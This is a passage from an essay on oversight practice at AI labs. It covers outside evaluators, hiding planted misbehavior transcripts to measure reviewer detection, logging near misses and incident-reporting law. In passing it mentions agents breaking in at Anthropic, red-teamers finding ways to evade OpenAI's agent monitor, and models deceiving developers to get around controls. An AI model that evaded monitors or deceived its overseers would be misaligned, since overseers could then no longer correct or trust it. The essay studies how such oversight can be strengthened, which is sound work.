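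Critics compared these terms with the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment existed yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

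OpenAI also wants assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish their findings, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. But if assessors find that a model is not ready for release, a long delay could mean that the public learns this only after the release.

Barkett and colleagues want evaluators who can get access without a lab's cooperation, are funded from outside the labs, and publish their own assessments. They would pattern these evaluators on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents independently of the aviation regulator and the industry and publishes its findings in full. Both labs' programs are voluntary, so neither meets that standard.

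Outside evaluators can become complacent too. After working with a lab's staff through several releases without incident, they may come to share the staff's confidence, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration came to trust Boeing. Rotating evaluators would help, though each new team would need weeks to become familiar with the lab.

### Planting problems for inspectors to find

Airports can directly test whether baggage screeners are paying attention. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A message then tells the screener that the threat was artificial if they flagged the bag, or that they missed it if they let the bag through. Managers can use the results to calculate what share of planted threats each screener finds.

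Planted threats also make threats less rare, which should help people miss fewer of them. In their 2007 experiments, Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to reduce people's tendency to miss rare targets, and most failed. Brief practice sessions with common targets and immediate feedback worked. Afterwards, people continued to search well when targets were rare and they got no feedback.

That result comes from a laboratory, and airports cannot easily measure the same benefit for real bombs, because they see very few and do not learn about the ones they miss. The share of planted images that screeners find also depends on how difficult the images are.

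A lab could hide 20 transcripts of known misbehavior among the thousands that its reviewers read. Suppose the reviewers find 14 of them, along with seven real problems. If real problems are as easy to spot as planted ones, the reviewers are catching about 70 percent, so there were probably about ten real problems and they missed three. With only 20 planted cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 46 to 88 percent, so the number of real problems could be anywhere from eight to 15.

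The lab could use the result in the first check, in place of the guess about how likely reviewers were to notice sabotage. The result would also help the lab judge software that searches transcripts. Anthropic's July search for break-ins was an accidental test of this kind, finding three of the four incidents now known.

Testers can also attack a monitoring system directly. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for ways to evade the system that watches its internal agents, and found several weaknesses. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI fixed the ones that affected its working systems, though METR had not verified this.

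Planted cases can give false comfort if they are easier to recognize than real ones. A lab can write convincing examples of misbehavior it has seen before, but it may not anticipate the new kinds that a stronger model will produce. Reviewers may also start to assume that anything alarming was planted. Airports deal with this by waiting until a screener has responded to an image before revealing that it was planted, and a lab could do the same.

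### Recording near misses as failures

In March 2026, attackers stole a digital key from METR and used it to run up a bill on public AI models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believed nobody had reached sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

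For each near miss, a lab could have staff record what stopped the harm, whether that barrier was there by design or by luck, and what would have happened without it. Each near miss would end the clean record, even if nobody was hurt. Staff would also describe the event as a disaster that almost happened, since research on near misses suggests this wording makes people more careful.

Counting near misses as failures can change a lab's estimate substantially. Under Laplace's rule, a lab with twelve clean releases should estimate a 1 in 14 chance that the next one fails. If one of the twelve was a near miss and the lab counts it as a failure, the estimate doubles to 1 in 7. That is too pessimistic if a reliable barrier stopped the harm, so the lab might count the event as half a failure, which gives about 11 percent. But people will be inclined to find reasons why each barrier was reliable,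 and a rule that counts each near miss as a full failure by default requires them to justify counting it as less.

Staff may stop reporting near misses if reports damage careers or delay launches. Barkett and colleagues recommend anonymous, no-fault reporting like the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports from American pilots and other aviation workers. They also want labs to investigate odd behavior by models instead of classifying it as a known risk. If a model misbehaves in one output in 10,000, ten million outputs will contain 1,000 cases, so a lab would have to group similar cases and investigate a sample from each group.

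California and the European Union already require labs to report some incidents. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the accompanying code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm.

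These duties mainly concern harm that has happened. Three of the four kinds of incident in the California law involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has become real. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it. Anthropic's break-ins hurt nobody, and the company found no attempt at concealment, so the law's wording probably would not have covered them. A lab that logged only what the law required would miss many of its most useful warnings.

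### Ritual, gaming and the cost of caution

People can complete a checklist without doing the work behind it. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reported that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent when eight hospitals around the world introduced the World Health Organization's surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) covered 101 hospitals and found that the death rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, which was not a statistically significant change. Ontario's hospitals had less room to improve, but some surgical teams may also have ticked the boxes without changing much else.

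Barkett and colleagues share this worry and doubt that extra rules alone will be enough. They would have safety staff report to people insulated from release deadlines and give them the authority to delay or stop a release. Managers who want to ship it could not overrule them. Anyone with a safety objection could put it in writing and get a written answer.

They also recommend releasing models in stages and requiring the lab to have positive evidence of safety before continuing at each stage. Nobody would have to prove danger to stop a release. This would make the six checks harder to treat as a formality, because an incomplete answer would hold up the release.

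Passing its checks may also lead a lab to give a model with a low score access to more systems, just as Anthropic's staff gave Mythos Preview more freedom after finding it reliable. This can be reasonable, but the earlier score would no longer apply, and the lab would have to score the model again with its new access.

Managers can game a score without lying. They might interpret "unexplained behavior" narrowly, or divide one risky release into several small ones. If the lab releases the coding agent with its old access limits and lifts those limits a month later, each step may pass although the two together would not. The lab could prevent this by comparing every change with the last fully reviewed model instead of last month's version. An outside evaluator could also score each release separately, and the lab would have to explain any differences.

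Delaying a model can do harm. The model might have helped doctors treat patients or companies find security flaws, and a careful lab that waits may fall behind a careless one. Suppose that two releases in every 100 are seriously dangerous, and that the checks stop one of those two but delay a fifth of the safe ones. The lab would delay about 20 safe releases for each dangerous one it stopped. That may be worthwhile if the danger is a catastrophe and the delay is six weeks, but not if the harm is minor and the delay lasts a year.

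The dangerous release would also be hard to tell from the 20 others, since nothing bad would have happened after any of the delays. Managers could look back at 21 apparently pointless delays and conclude that the checks were too strict. To give them better evidence, the lab would need to record what its staff found and fixed during each delay, even if they found nothing.
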